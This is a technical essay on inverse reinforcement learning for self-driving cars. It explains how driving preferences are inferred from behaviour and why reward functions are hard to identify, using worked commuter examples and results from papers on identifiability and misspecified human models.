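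The slider's measure of aggressiveness, though, came from a formula. The network learned from pairs of maneuvers, each labeled to show which was more aggressive. To save labor, Liu and colleagues used a hand-written rule to label them. The rule gives more points for speed and throttle. When another vehicle is within 20 meters, it adds points for being close to it and for straying from the lane. The researchers call this preference learning, and the mathematics is the same, but the labels don't record anyone's preferences.

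### What the ten pairs taught the planner

The mobility vehicle project is the only one of the four that built its reward on maximum entropy IRL. At each recorded moment, a planning program generated a set of possible movements for the next three seconds. Morales and Ferreri treated the movement closest to what the driver did as the driver's choice, and fitted weights that made those choices probable. The weighted features included the distance between the two vehicles, their speed, and how far each was from its lane.

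To test whether the weights held for new people, they fitted the model ten times, each time leaving out one pair and then testing the model on that pair. The drivers' actual choices ranked at 0.898 on average, on a scale where 1 means the actual choice came out on top and 0.5 is chance. The lowest score for any pair was 0.848. So the ten pairs made much the same trade-offs, at least when driving side by side down a corridor as instructed.

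More of that success came from choosing sensible features and preferred values than from the weights IRL then fitted. The log-likelihoods in the paper imply that a random guess gives the driver's choice a typical probability of 0.8%. Weighting every feature equally raises this to 2.3%, and using the fitted weights raises it to 3.5%.

The researchers also had to change several weights after fitting them, because fitting one moment at a time cannot detect problems that build up over a run, such as the two vehicles swapping sides or one of them spinning on the spot. They overrode the preferred speed too. The estimate from the drivers' median speeds was 1.09 meters per second, but a limiter had capped the vehicles at 1.24, which kept the estimate low. As with the gate in Nottingham, an external constraint looked like a preference in the data.

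The form of the reward is a further problem. The drivers switched every few seconds between riding close together on a diagonal, about 1 meter apart, and riding abreast, about 1.6 meters apart. The reward allows only one preferred distance, so the planner settled on a formation in between and stayed there. In simulation, it kept the vehicles side by side 81% to 92% of the time in a clear corridor, compared with 53% to 56% for the drivers. The researchers consider this an improvement because the passengers are supposed to be having a conversation. They may well be right, but that is their judgment of what the ride is for, and the drivers spent nearly half their time not riding side by side.

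### The same driver on a different road

Basu and colleagues found that the amount of extra caution the student passengers wanted, compared with their own driving, depended significantly on the task. A single number for aggressiveness captures this poorly. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that one slider setting may produce full acceleration from a standstill and a slow turn at an intersection, and that a passenger might have to keep adjusting it. Dong and colleagues had the same difficulty measuring style, because 80 kilometers per hour can be aggressive in a city and timid on a highway, so they scaled the measurements separately for each route.

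Learning a separate reward for every situation would require separate data for each one. In *Context Matters*, Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu (2025) propose an approach that needs less data. They assume that a person cares about the same things in every situation, but that the situation changes how much each feature matters to those things. In their example, the owner of a kitchen robot arm always values safety over speed, so the arm can pass right over the stove when it is off but should keep away when it is hot.

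In their model, each raw feature $\phi_i$ passes through a learned function that also takes in the state $s$, and the reward is built on the results. In the simplest case it is a weighted sum:

$$R(s) = \sum_i \theta_i\, \phi_i'\big(\phi_i(s),\, s\big)$$

The weights $\theta_i$ describe the person. The adjusted features $\phi_i'$ describe what the situation does to each feature.

Suppose a driver gives safety a weight of 10, and dropping back from 30 to 60 meters behind the next car loses 2 points for the added travel time. On a dry road, 30 meters is already nearly as safe as 60, so dropping back raises the adjusted safety feature only from 0.9 to 1. That adds 1 point, so the driver keeps the 30-meter gap. On ice, dropping back raises the feature from 0.3 to 0.8, which adds 5 points, so the driver drops back. The weight on safety is 10 on both roads, but a program that recorded only the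 gap in meters would need a different weight for each, and the driver's values would seem to change with the weather.

To learn the adjusted features, the robot shows a person two situations and asks in which one it better respects a feature, such as keeping its distance from the stove. With simulated users, the method reached the same accuracy as the alternatives with a tenth as many questions about preferences. In a study with 12 people, participants could answer such questions but disagreed about how context should matter, which makes it harder to learn the adjustments once and reuse them for everyone.

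The tests used three features at a time and a few things that could vary, such as the heat of the stove and the fullness of a cup. A road has many more. The method also assumes that the weights stay fixed. That seems right for ice, which changes how dangerous a short gap is. It seems less right for a passenger who is late for work, because the gap is as dangerous as before but time is more valuable. Wang and colleagues handle that case by changing the weights. A car would need both kinds of adjustment, and would have to work out which one each situation called for.

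### Passengers, other drivers and the law

A car that suits its owner may still be bad for everyone else. In one of the emergency-braking tests by Wang and colleagues, an aggressive instruction lowered a driver's score for overall driving quality from 95 to 84. The owner may accept the extra risk for a faster trip, but a pedestrian faces that risk without benefiting from it. The researchers limit how far any style can go, so in practice they decide for the pedestrian how much risk is acceptable.

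The mobility vehicles have an explicit term for this. Each one chooses its movement by maximizing

$$(1-\gamma)\,U_{\text{own}} + \gamma\,U_{\text{partner}}$$

where each $U$ measures how well the movement suits one of the two vehicles, and $\gamma$ is the consideration given to the partner. At $\gamma = 0$ a vehicle ignores its partner, and at $\gamma = 1$ it ignores itself. Morales and Ferreri set $\gamma$ to 0.5 by hand.

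The same formula could describe a merge. If letting another car in delays the passenger by two seconds and saves the other driver five, the car should yield when $5\gamma > 2(1-\gamma)$, or when $\gamma$ is above about 0.29. An equal weighting was reasonable for pairs who knew each other and had agreed to ride together, but strangers at a merge have no such agreement. A person who never lets anyone in behaves like someone with a low $\gamma$. IRL could recover that accurately, but it would be strange to conclude that the person's car should treat other drivers the same way.

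A car could also take guidance from the drivers around it. *Social Cohesion in Autonomous Driving* (2018) starts from the idea that if all the humans nearby are consistently doing something, the car probably should too. If every car ahead swings wide around a stretch of road that looks empty, the sensors may have missed something there. In a user study, people were surprisingly tolerant of the mistakes such a car might make. But the car would also copy bad habits, such as speeding on a road where everyone drives 15 miles per hour over the limit.

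The law can't always override the rest, because sometimes the right thing to do is to break a rule. Xu and colleagues criticize NAVSIM's scoring partly because it heavily penalizes leaving the road, although a car may have good reason to put two wheels on the verge to avoid an accident. Their own scale leaves more to the raters. An illegal move and an unsafe one each carry a basic deduction of 2 points, the same as two cases of needless braking. Raters can separate a technical offense from a near miss only by using their discretion to deduct more. None of the five criteria covers how the ride feels to the passenger, except where braking is unnecessary.

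Even people riding in the same car may disagree about how it should drive. One of the University of Michigan researchers imagines a shared car that contacts a rider's phone and adopts that rider's preferred driving style. If one rider were late for a flight and another were prone to carsickness, the car would receive two sets of preferences, and knowing both perfectly would not settle how fast it should take the next bend.

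## Can different goals produce the same behavior?

The difficulties so far have come from people and data: drivers who had never heard of a shortcut, maps with errors, and passengers who want something other than what they do when driving themselves. Even without these problems, an observer couldn't work out a commuter's reward function, because many reward functions lead to exactly the same choices. This is true even if the commuter chooses exactly as the behavioral model assumes and the observer has watched long enough to know the probability of every choice in every state. Researchers use the term identifiability for how far such perfect data would narrow down the reward function.

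### Harmless differences

Some of the ambiguity is only about units. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, compare it to the choice between dollars and cents. Doubling every reward, or adding the same amount to the reward at every step, does not change what an optimal agent does, so they argue that an observer should ignore such differences.

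A reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal, so watching an optimal agent can't rule it out, even across a hundred environments. No algorithm can guarantee that it will recognize an agent whose reward really is zero, because that agent may happen to behave as if it had a goal. Zero reward is easier to rule out if people choose actions probabilistically, as in Boltzmann rationality, because a person with no preferences would then choose every action equally often.

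Adding a constant to the reward for every step leaves the best behavior unchanged only if the agent can't change the number of steps. In the Pittsburgh taxi model, for example, trips end, so subtracting an extra point for every road segment favors routes with fewer segments. Most of the theorems below assume that the task goes on forever or lasts a fixed number of steps, which rules out this problem.

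### Moving reward from one step to the next

A second ambiguity causes more trouble. The main road to the station has two stretches of six minutes, worth −6 each. Now suppose that the first stretch is worth −1 and the second −11. The total is still −12, so a driver who likes the first stretch and hates the second has exactly as much reason to take the main road as one who finds both equally dull. Watching them choose routes won't reveal which is which, because everyone who drives the first stretch also drives the second. (A side street at the halfway point wouldn't help if the second driver also disliked the side street by five extra points.)

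In 1999, Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell described the general recipe, which researchers call potential shaping. Choose any function $\Phi$ that assigns a number, its potential, to each state, and replace the reward $r$ with

$$r'(s,a,s') = r(s,a) + \beta\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where $\beta$ is the discount factor. The agent receives the potential of the state it enters and pays back the potential of the state it leaves. The example above uses a potential of 5 at the halfway point, 0 everywhere else, and no discount. Over a whole sequence of states $s_0, s_1, s_2, \dots$, the added terms come to

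$$\big[\beta\Phi(s_1) - \Phi(s_0)\big] + \beta\big[\beta\Phi(s_2) - \Phi(s_1)\big] + \beta^2\big[\beta\Phi(s_3) - \Phi(s_2)\big] + \cdots = -\Phi(s_0)$$

The $\beta\Phi(s_1)$ in the first bracket cancels the $-\beta\Phi(s_1)$ from the second, and later terms cancel in the same way. After $n$ steps only $\beta^n\Phi(s_n) - \Phi(s_0)$ is left, and $\beta^n$ shrinks to zero as $n$ grows. (On an undiscounted trip, the potential of the destination also remains, but it is the same for every route.) The agent can't change where it starts, so every policy's total shifts by the same amount and the best policy doesn't change.

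This is the safe kind of reward shaping mentioned in an earlier section. A designer who wants to reward progress can set the potential to minus the remaining distance. The car then earns points for getting closer and loses them for moving away, so driving in a circle earns nothing, unlike in the boat race.

Potential shaping is safe for a designer because it doesn't change which behavior is best, and for the same reason an observer can't detect it. The most detailed Google Maps reward has a separate number for each road segment. One could add a point to every road that leads into some junction and subtract a point from every road that leads out of it, as long as every road's reward stayed at or below zero, as the program requires. Every route through the junction would keep the same total reward, and for any trip that starts or ends there, the totals for all the routes would change by the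 same amount. The model would make the same predictions for all 110 million trips, so the number for a single road is weak evidence of how drivers feel about that road.

A reward built from a few features usually avoids this problem. If the only feature is minutes, two six-minute stretches must get the same reward, so one can't be worth −1 and the other −11.

### One free number for every state

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out how large the ambiguity is for entropy-regularized agents, which choose according to the softened Bellman equation. Such an agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ with probability $\pi(a \mid s) = e^{(Q(s,a)-V(s))/\lambda}$, where $\lambda$ sets how random its choices are. Taking logarithms and writing out $Q$ gives the reward in terms of the policy, the transition probabilities and the value $V$ of each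 state. The observer knows everything in that formula except $V$. The theorem is that any function $v$ will do in its place:

$$r(s,a) = \lambda \log \pi(a \mid s) + v(s) - \beta \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\, v(s')$$

Whatever $v$ one picks, this reward produces exactly the observed policy, and no other rewards do.

Counting unknowns gives the same answer. A town with 1,000 junctions and three possible turns at each has 3,000 rewards to find. The probabilities of the three turns at a junction must add up to 1, so the policy supplies only two independent numbers per junction, or 2,000 in total. That leaves 1,000 free numbers, one for each junction.

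The simplest choice is $v = 0$, which makes the reward $\lambda \log \pi(a \mid s)$. A driver with this reward values the turns themselves rather than reaching a destination, and the turns the driver makes most often earn the highest reward. This reward reproduces the behavior exactly but doesn't explain why the driver makes those turns.

The ambiguity can also arise when agents don't discount the future in the standard way. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) proves that a modified form of potential shaping can't be detected from the behavior of agents whose preferences shift over time and who plan around those shifts.

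### When the barrier comes down more often

This ambiguity doesn't matter in the environment where the observer recorded the commuter, because every reward that fits the commuter's behavior leads to the same driving there. But those rewards can lead to different driving elsewhere, and the main argument for inferring a reward was that a car could use it elsewhere.

Suppose a commuter cares only about minutes and chooses with $\lambda = 1$. The commuter loses 6 points on the last stretch of the lane, and another 5 waiting at the level crossing if the barrier is down, which happens one morning in five. On average the lane is worth −11 and the main road −12, so the commuter takes the lane on 73% of mornings. A second commuter finds the last stretch tiresome and loses 7 points there, but reads the news at the barrier and loses nothing by waiting. The first commuter loses an average of $0.2 \times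 5 = 1$ point by waiting, which equals the extra point the second loses on the last stretch. The lane is therefore worth −11 on average to both, and the second commuter also takes it on 73% of mornings.

Then the railway adds more trains, and the barrier is down three mornings in five.

| Route and reward | Barrier down 1 in 5 | Barrier down 3 in 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Main road, either commuter | −12 | −12 |
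| Lane, if waiting costs 5 | −11 | −13 |
| Lane, if waiting costs 0 | −11 | −11 |

The first commuter would now prefer the main road. A car that had learned the second commuter's reward would keep taking the lane, and the first commuter would lose a minute a day on average.

The error can be far larger. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) shows that when rewards depend on how an action turns out, the learned reward is "essentially unconstrained" in a new environment if the transition probabilities change in enough states. For instance, suppose a reward gives 21 points for finding the barrier down and subtracts 6.5 for finding it up. Nobody has this reward, but it fits every recorded morning because it averages −1 under the old timetable. Under the new timetable, it averages +10.

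A new discount factor can cause a similar error even if the roads stay the same. With $\beta = 0.9$, a potential of 5 at the halfway point makes the two stretches of the main road worth −1.5 and −11. The discounted total is −11.4, the same as with −6 and −6, so the car still prefers the lane, which is worth −10.2. Suppose the designers then train the car with $\beta = 0.5$. Under the original reward, the main road is worth −9. The lane has a four-minute stretch, then a six-minute stretch, and any wait comes at the very end, so it is worth $-4 - 0.5 \times 6 - 0.25 \times 0.2 \times 5 = -7.25$, and the car should take it. Under the reshaped reward, the main road is worth −7, so the car takes the main road instead. According to *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024), this problem is general: data that can't reveal potential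 shaping can't guarantee good results under a different discount factor.

Closing a road is different. If the main road shuts, both commuters' rewards still put the lane at −11 and the 14-minute detour at −14. Removing an option doesn't change what the other options lead to, so the shifts still cancel. For the same reason, a closure can't help an observer tell the two commuters apart, which is a pity, because road closures are about the commonest experiment that a city runs on its drivers. (A closure does reveal the second choice of someone who always takes the best route. If choices are probabilistic, the observer already knew it from the frequencies.)

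### The same person in a changed world

The new timetable that misleads the car would help an observer. A commuter who minds waiting would cut back on the lane from 73% of mornings to 27%, while one who doesn't mind would stay at 73%. Let $a$ be the cost of the last stretch and $w$ the cost of waiting, and take the other costs as known. For the first commuter, the two timetables give

$$a + 0.2w = 7, \qquad a + 0.6w = 9$$

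so $w = 5$ and $a = 6$.

Cao and colleagues prove more generally that observing people with the same reward in two environments, or with two discount factors, determines the reward up to an added constant, provided the two situations differ enough. Roughly, this means that any reshaping of the reward, other than adding a constant, would change behavior in at least one of them. The new timetable doesn't meet this condition. We can infer the cost of waiting from it, but not how the main road's 12 points divide between its two stretches, because nothing about reaching the halfway point has changed.

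*Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* restates this condition as one that a computer can check by calculating the rank of a matrix built from the transition probabilities and discount factors. The researchers tested it on a grid of 100 squares in two environments, where 40% of moves in one and 20% in the other went to a random neighboring square. The condition held, and the recovered reward matched the true one up to a constant. It also held when the environment stayed the same and only the discount factor changed.

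Comparing behavior under two discount factors would be hard with real drivers. An observer would need two people who want exactly the same things but differ in patience, and would have to know how patient each one is. The observer would normally have to infer patience from choices too.

An observer can sometimes use a deadline instead of a second environment. On the last step before a fixed deadline, an agent considers only the immediate reward and any final payoff. On earlier steps, it also considers the rewards that later steps could bring. Comparing its last choices with its earlier ones can separate immediate rewards from future ones, if the observer knows the final payoff and the available actions lead to varied enough situations. This method suits a taxi driver whose shift ends at six better than a commuter whose trip ends on arrival, because only the driver's stopping time is fixed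 in advance.

If the state includes something that no action affects, such as the weather, the reward can't be identified, no matter how many experts one watches. A commuter may love rain, but if it rains equally on every route, the choice of route can't show it. This is usually harmless, since a machine that learns from the commuter can't change the weather either. In one test, wind pushed agents around a grid. After watching four experts who faced different winds, the researchers still couldn't identify the reward, but the one they recovered led to optimal behavior under new winds. The paper proves that a recovered reward transfers safely to a new environment exactly when watching another expert there would teach the observer nothing more about the reward.

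Knowing which features the reward depends on helps here as well. In a 400-state model of a company's investment decisions, two environments were not enough to determine the reward. Once the researchers assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of three known quantities, the same two environments determined it exactly.

For real drivers, then, the most promising data would come from the same people before and after a change in what their actions lead to, such as a new train timetable or new traffic lights. Their wishes would have to stay the same, and they would have to know about the change. A commuter who hated waiting but hadn't noticed the extra trains would still take the lane on 73% of mornings, and the two equations would wrongly put their dislike of waiting at zero.

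### Choosing the tests

An observer could choose which situations to put a person in, rather than wait for circumstances to change. Amin and Singh illustrate this with a maze in which an agent always takes the shortest path to one square, X. The agent may value only X, or it may also value another square, Y, but less. The experimenter moves the walls so that X is at least 11 steps away and Y at most four. If the agent now goes to Y, then Y has value, and the experimenter can use the distances to estimate how much it is worth compared with X.

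An experimenter who could build any environment would need only about 27 to infer how much an agent values each of 1,000 states, though the agent would have to reveal what it would do in every state of each one. The experimenter first runs a knockout tournament, pairing up the states and letting the agent choose between the two in each pair. Each round takes one environment and halves the number of candidates for the best state. A second tournament finds the worst. The experimenter then has the agent choose between each other state and a gamble between the best and the worst, and adjusts the odds until the agent is close to indifferent. Each tournament takes about ten rounds, and seven rounds of gambles are enough to estimate every state's value to within 1% of the difference between the best and the worst.

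Some environments can't be created in practice. For example, no city can offer a driver a gamble between its best and worst streets. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) instead assumes a fixed list of environments. Its algorithm first tries each one to get a rough estimate of the reward. It then repeatedly chooses the environment that would reveal the most about whatever is still uncertain and matters for transfer. After $n$ rounds, the loss from using the learned reward in any environment on the list is roughly proportional to $1/n$, however long the list is. In experiments, the algorithm needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than other methods to learn an equally transferable reward.

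The guarantee assumes that the features are known and that the expert is as consistent as the algorithm supposes. A less consistent expert adds an error proportional to the shortfall. Villin and colleagues mention driving simulators as a suitable use, since changing the simulated road conditions costs little compared with a skilled driver's time. A simulator could keep the barrier down as often as the observer liked. But drivers in a simulator have no real train to catch, so they may not weigh waiting as they would on the way to work.

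When demonstrations come from only one environment, researchers have to choose by convention among the rewards that fit them. Hao, van der Laan and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, consider a car that must drive on city streets after learning from demonstrations on a test track. They first fix a normalization, which is a rule for choosing one reward. They then solve for the reward and the city policy together, which makes the policy less sensitive to errors in the reward estimate than solving for one after the other. They confirmed this in a simulator of sepsis treatment.

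But the choice of normalization can affect what the car does. A common normalization in economics sets the reward of one action to zero in every state. At the barrier the car can only wait, so the penalty for waiting becomes zero, and the car keeps taking the lane under the new timetable. Better statistics can't correct this, because the normalization sets the wrong reward before estimation begins.

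### Keeping every reward that fits

Another approach is to estimate the whole set of compatible rewards instead of choosing one, as Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli (2023) do in *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. This is like reporting that the neighbor's school penalty is "at least one point" instead of picking five. If the expert always acts optimally, a short formula gives exactly the rewards in this set. Its inputs are any value for each state at each step and any penalty of zero or more for each action the expert never takes.

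The drawback is the amount of data required. The number of samples needed for a given accuracy grows with the cube of the number of steps and, on a large map, with the square of the number of states. Doubling the number of junctions would take about four times as much data. The analysis also assumes that the observer can ask what the expert would do in any state. A real driver would have to say what they would do at junctions they never visit.

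Shrinking the set of rewards that fit the behavior with an extra assumption, for example that the reward depends only on where the driver is, can make the result fragile. Suppose that two routes each lead past a lake about half the time, depending on diversions, and are otherwise alike. If the driver's usual route passes the lake slightly more often than the other, the driver must like the lake, and if slightly less often, must dislike it. A tiny error in the estimated frequencies can reverse the conclusion. Metelli and colleagues prove that without such restrictions, small errors in the estimates of how the world works change the set only slightly.

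When several reward functions fit the evidence about a person's preferences, a system acting for that person still has to choose what to do. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, propose making the choice with the smallest worst-case loss across those rewards, and reporting how large that loss could be. In their example, a simulated person called Alice has preferences about objects on a three-lane road, and the task is to estimate how much she prefers always steering right to always steering left. The true answer is 0.39. After six pieces of information about her preferences, including one demonstration, the compatible rewards gave answers from −0.62 to 1.02. The method returned the midpoint, 0.20, which can't be wrong by more than 0.82, while a reward picked arbitrarily from the set could have been wrong by 1.64. The range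 also includes zero, so the evidence had not settled which way of steering Alice preferred, and an algorithm that returned a single reward would not have shown this.

This method requires nothing more from drivers, but it does need limits on what they might plausibly want. If waiting at the barrier carries a penalty of between 0 and 10 points for the commuter, then under the new timetable the penalty is between 11 and 15 points for the lane and 12 for the main road. The lane could be up to 3 points worse than the main road, and the main road at most 1 point worse than the lane, so a cautious car takes the main road. If the upper limit were 4 points instead of 10, the lane could be at most 0.6 points worse, and the same car would take the lane. A second paper, *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025), acknowledges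 that without such a limit the worst case is infinitely bad, and that it isn't clear what bias the limit introduces.

Their alternative is to average over the compatible rewards, using a prior that doesn't favor any policy. For an entropy-regularized expert who visits every state, the average is $\log \pi(a \mid s)$ after rescaling, the same empty reward that came from setting $v = 0$. In new environments, this reward tends to make the agent repeat the expert's actions, even in a test where the researchers had reversed the controls so that "left" moved the agent right. At the level crossing, it gives the car −0.31 for choosing the lane, −1.31 for the main road and 0 for waiting, so the car takes the lane no matter how often the barrier is down. The prior gives equal probability to enjoying the wait and hating it, so the two cancel out. Almost anyone would say that hating it is more likely,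 but they would know this from their own experience of waiting, not from the recorded mornings.

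## Can the method tell a mistake from a preference?

In the example of routes A and B, the drivers acted as if a left turn were as bad as 2.5 extra minutes. That calculation assumed they knew how long the routes take. Suppose instead that they don't mind left turns but wrongly believe each one adds 2.5 minutes to a trip. Route A really takes 10 minutes, but they think its three left turns bring it to 17.5. Route B takes 12. At 0.2 points per minute, they value A at −3.5 and B at −2.4, as before, so 75% of them take B. They also make the same choices as before between routes C and D, and between any other two routes, because the false belief lowers each route's value by as much as the dislike did.

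A car that follows the inferred reward takes route B and adds two minutes to every trip these drivers make. But a car that ignored the penalty would make a bigger mistake if the drivers really disliked left turns. It would save them two minutes but make three turns that bother them as much as 7.5 minutes of driving, a net loss worth 5.5 minutes. So a car that couldn't tell which was true should take B unless it considered the false belief at least 73% likely, a probability it can't get from the recorded trips.

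### Perfect data and unlimited computing power

Paul Christiano argued in *The easy goal inference problem is still hard* (2015) that more data won't be enough to tell mistakes from preferences. His "easy" problem assumes a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations, and unlimited computing power to study it. The task is to get from this table to any reasonable account of what the person wants, and Christiano considered it wide open. A program that reproduces the table perfectly will act only as well as the person does. To do better, it has to treat some entries as mistakes, and the table doesn't mark which ones.

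*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) turned this worry into theorems. It describes a person as a reward function $R$ paired with a planner $p$, its term for a behavioral model. The planner turns any reward function into a policy and contains all the person's skill, false beliefs and bad habits. A pair explains an observed policy $\pi$ if $p(R) = \pi$. In the left-turn example, one such pair is a dislike of left turns with an accurate planner, and another is indifference to left turns with a planner that overestimates how long they take.

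"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" first proves that every reward function fits every policy, given a suitable planner. The proof uses a planner that ignores the reward and always produces the observed policy. For example, a driver who commutes to the station every morning might want to circle the block forever, but plan so badly that she drives to the station instead. Her behavior alone can't rule this out.

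This makes it impossible to guarantee a good result. Regret is the amount of true reward lost by following the wrong policy. Let $V_R(\pi)$ be the total that a policy earns under $R$. If the true reward might be either $R$ or its exact opposite, $-R$, the regrets of any policy under the two add up to

$$\big[\max V_R - V_R(\pi)\big] + \big[V_R(\pi) - \min V_R\big] = \max V_R - \min V_R$$

The right-hand side is the regret of the worst possible policy. So whatever the car does, its regret will be at least half that much under one of the two rewards. Choosing between the best and the worst policy by coin toss gives exactly half under both. Armstrong and Mindermann take the general version of this result from a 2017 paper by Tom Everitt and colleagues.

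### The shortest explanation

Nobody would take the frustrated block-circler seriously, and an obvious reason is that the explanation seems needlessly elaborate. Scientists routinely prefer the simplest theory that fits the data. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given object, and argue that it doesn't help here. Three absurd explanations of any driver turn out to be very simple:

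- The driver wants nothing at all, and the planner is just a list of what the driver does.
- The driver gets a point for each action that they in fact take, and always picks the action with the highest immediate reward.
- The driver loses a point for each action that they in fact take, and always picks the worst one.

The three absurd explanations are simple because each can be built from the shortest explanation that fits the driver's behavior, whether or not that one is sensible. A few lines added to the shortest explanation's program make it run the planner on the reward, which gives the driver's policy. A few more lines build any of the three absurd explanations from that policy. So none of them can be much longer than the shortest explanation.

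The sensible explanation also has an opposite that predicts the same trips. Flipping the sign of both the reward and the planner turns a driver who wants to save time and is good at it into one who wants to waste time and is equally bad at it. Control engineers write programs that minimize a cost, while economists write programs that maximize a utility, and the two can be equally long and choose identical routes. Nothing in the code shows whether the number stands for something the driver wants or wants to avoid.

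The remaining step is to argue that the sensible explanation is longer than the absurd ones. Armstrong and Mindermann call this a conjecture and support it with examples. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of people's wants would have to separate the error from the preference in every such case. The behavior doesn't contain that information, and people from different cultures separate the two differently.

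### How much the theorems prove

The argument about simplicity depends on the programming language. Someone could invent a language where the sensible explanation is the single character "0" and all the others are very long. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge this and restrict their claim to "reasonable" languages, in which operations like adding a minus sign take little code. There is no agreed definition of a reasonable language, and the exact amount of code matters because, under the usual simplicity prior, each additional bit halves an explanation's probability. Twenty extra bits make an explanation about a million times less likely. A gap of that size is consistent with the theorems, but the comparison between engineers and economists suggests that the gap for the reversed reward could be close to zero.

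The conjecture is also open to doubt. Daniel Kokotajlo argued in a 2019 reply that similar reasoning would count against physics. The history of the universe can also be divided into laws and starting conditions in absurd ways, yet physicists still do well by favoring simplicity, because the real laws compress an enormous number of observations. If people's real wants and failings together give the most compact description of what they do, the sensible explanation could be the shortest after all. The absurd explanations would then be a few lines longer, but the one with the reversed reward would still be about as short as the sensible one.

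The theorems also concern only behavior, as described by a complete policy, which includes everything the person would say. Asking drivers whether they mind left turns therefore doesn't escape the theorems, because their answers would also fit a planner that makes people misreport what they want. But a policy doesn't include what happens inside a driver's head. A neuroscientist who found an estimate of 17.5 minutes for route A in a driver's brain would have good evidence of a false belief, but would first have to decide which brain activity counts as an estimate.

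Armstrong and Mindermann present their result as an instance of the philosopher David Hume's point that facts about what is the case don't imply what ought to be the case without a further premise. Here the facts are the behavior, and the further premise is an assumption about the planner. The comparison fits only in part, because whether the drivers dislike turning left and how long they think a turn takes are both facts about them. An observer who can't tell these apart lacks evidence about something hidden, which is common in science. Hume's point applies at the next step, when someone decides that the car should serve the drivers' wants and correct their beliefs, instead of serving both as they stand.

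Assuming only that people get more of what they want than they would by acting at random is enough to rule out the reversed reward and the driver who wants nothing. Boltzmann rationality includes this assumption whenever $\kappa$ is positive. Requiring the reward to depend only on a few features, such as minutes and turns, rules out the driver who wants to do whatever they do. But neither assumption helps choose between the two explanations of the left turns, because both describe ordinary, fairly competent people. Cases like that are a more serious practical problem than the absurd ones.

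### When the behavioral model is nearly right

Skalse and Abate point out that a complete account of how preferences lead to behavior would answer many of the main questions in psychology and artificial intelligence. Every IRL program will therefore use a behavioral model that is partly wrong. This would be tolerable if a nearly right model gave a nearly right reward.

The method can tell some kinds of error from preferences. In a 2023 paper, Skalse and Abate proved that assuming Boltzmann rationality still leads to the best policy in the original environment if the action a person takes most often in each state is the best one, however their lapses are distributed among the other actions. Assuming perfect optimality is much more fragile. But even the Boltzmann model protects only against random error. Most of the drivers with the false belief take route B, so their most frequent action is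 the wrong one.

Errors about patience, or about how the world works, are more dangerous. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* proves that if the program assumes even a slightly wrong discount factor or slightly wrong transition probabilities, the inferred reward can be as much as halfway from the true reward to its opposite. This happens because choices reveal differences in $Q$, and to get from these to the reward, the program has to subtract the discounted value of what comes next. Suppose two turns lead to places whose values differ by 500 points. If the assumed discount factor is wrong by 0.01, the program misjudges the difference between the two turns' rewards by 5 points, as much as the school penalty, even if it values both places correctly. This error grows as the future matters more.

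A mistake about probabilities works in a similar way. Take a commuter for whom waiting at the level crossing costs 5 points. The barrier is down one morning in five, but the commuter's beliefs about this may be distorted. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, express many known biases as changes to the Bellman equation. To model an illusion of control, they raise each probability to a power $n$ and rescale, which makes likely outcomes seem nearly certain. To model optimism, they multiply each probability by $e^{\omega v}$, where $v$ is the value of the outcome, and rescale again. A negative $\omega$ gives pessimism. Applied to the barrier, these formulas produce very different inferences from the same dislike of waiting, if the observer assumes that the commuter's beliefs are accurate:

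| Commuter's bias | Acts as if the barrier is down | Inferred cost of waiting |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 morning in 5 | 5.0 |
| Illusion of control ($n = 2$) | 1 morning in 17 | 1.5 |
| Optimism ($\omega = 0.2$) | 1 morning in 12 | 2.1 |
| Pessimism ($\omega = -0.2$) | 2 mornings in 5 | 10.1 |

### A bad result and a good one

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) proved a negative and a positive result in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*. The negative result applies to actions on a continuous scale, such as steering angles. For any behavioral model and any recorded data, one can construct a person who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts, but whose inferred reward has a squared error of more than half the largest possible value. Under certain rewards, this person is far more likely than the model predicts to steer at precisely the recorded angles, down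 to many decimal places. These spikes of probability are so narrow that they hardly change the person's overall behavior, but they dominate the inference. Hong and colleagues admit that the construction is adversarial, and it is hard to imagine a driver like this.

The good result needs a condition called strong log-concavity. Roughly, as the reward for an option rises, a person who already prefers that option must not switch away from it. Someone who prefers chocolate to vanilla shouldn't turn to vanilla because chocolate got better. Under this condition,

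$$E\,\lVert \tilde\theta - \theta^* \rVert^2 \le \frac{2}{c}\, D$$

where $\theta^*$ are the true reward weights, $\tilde\theta$ the inferred ones, and $D$ is a standard measure (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) of how far the person's real choice probabilities are from the model's. The constant $c$ is larger the more strongly behavior depends on the weights. If $D$ is 0.01 and $c$ is 2, the weights are typically off by no more than 0.1. The bound is on the squared error, so a model has to get four times closer to real behavior to halve the guaranteed error in the weights.

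The two groups reach different conclusions largely because they consider different sets of possible rewards. Hong and colleagues assume that the data single out one set of weights, which rules out the ambiguity that exists even under a correct model. Skalse and Abate allow every possible reward, including those with a separate number for each state and action. A planner with 22 features is closer to the case Hong and colleagues study, and a Google Maps reward with 360 million numbers is closer to Skalse and Abate's.

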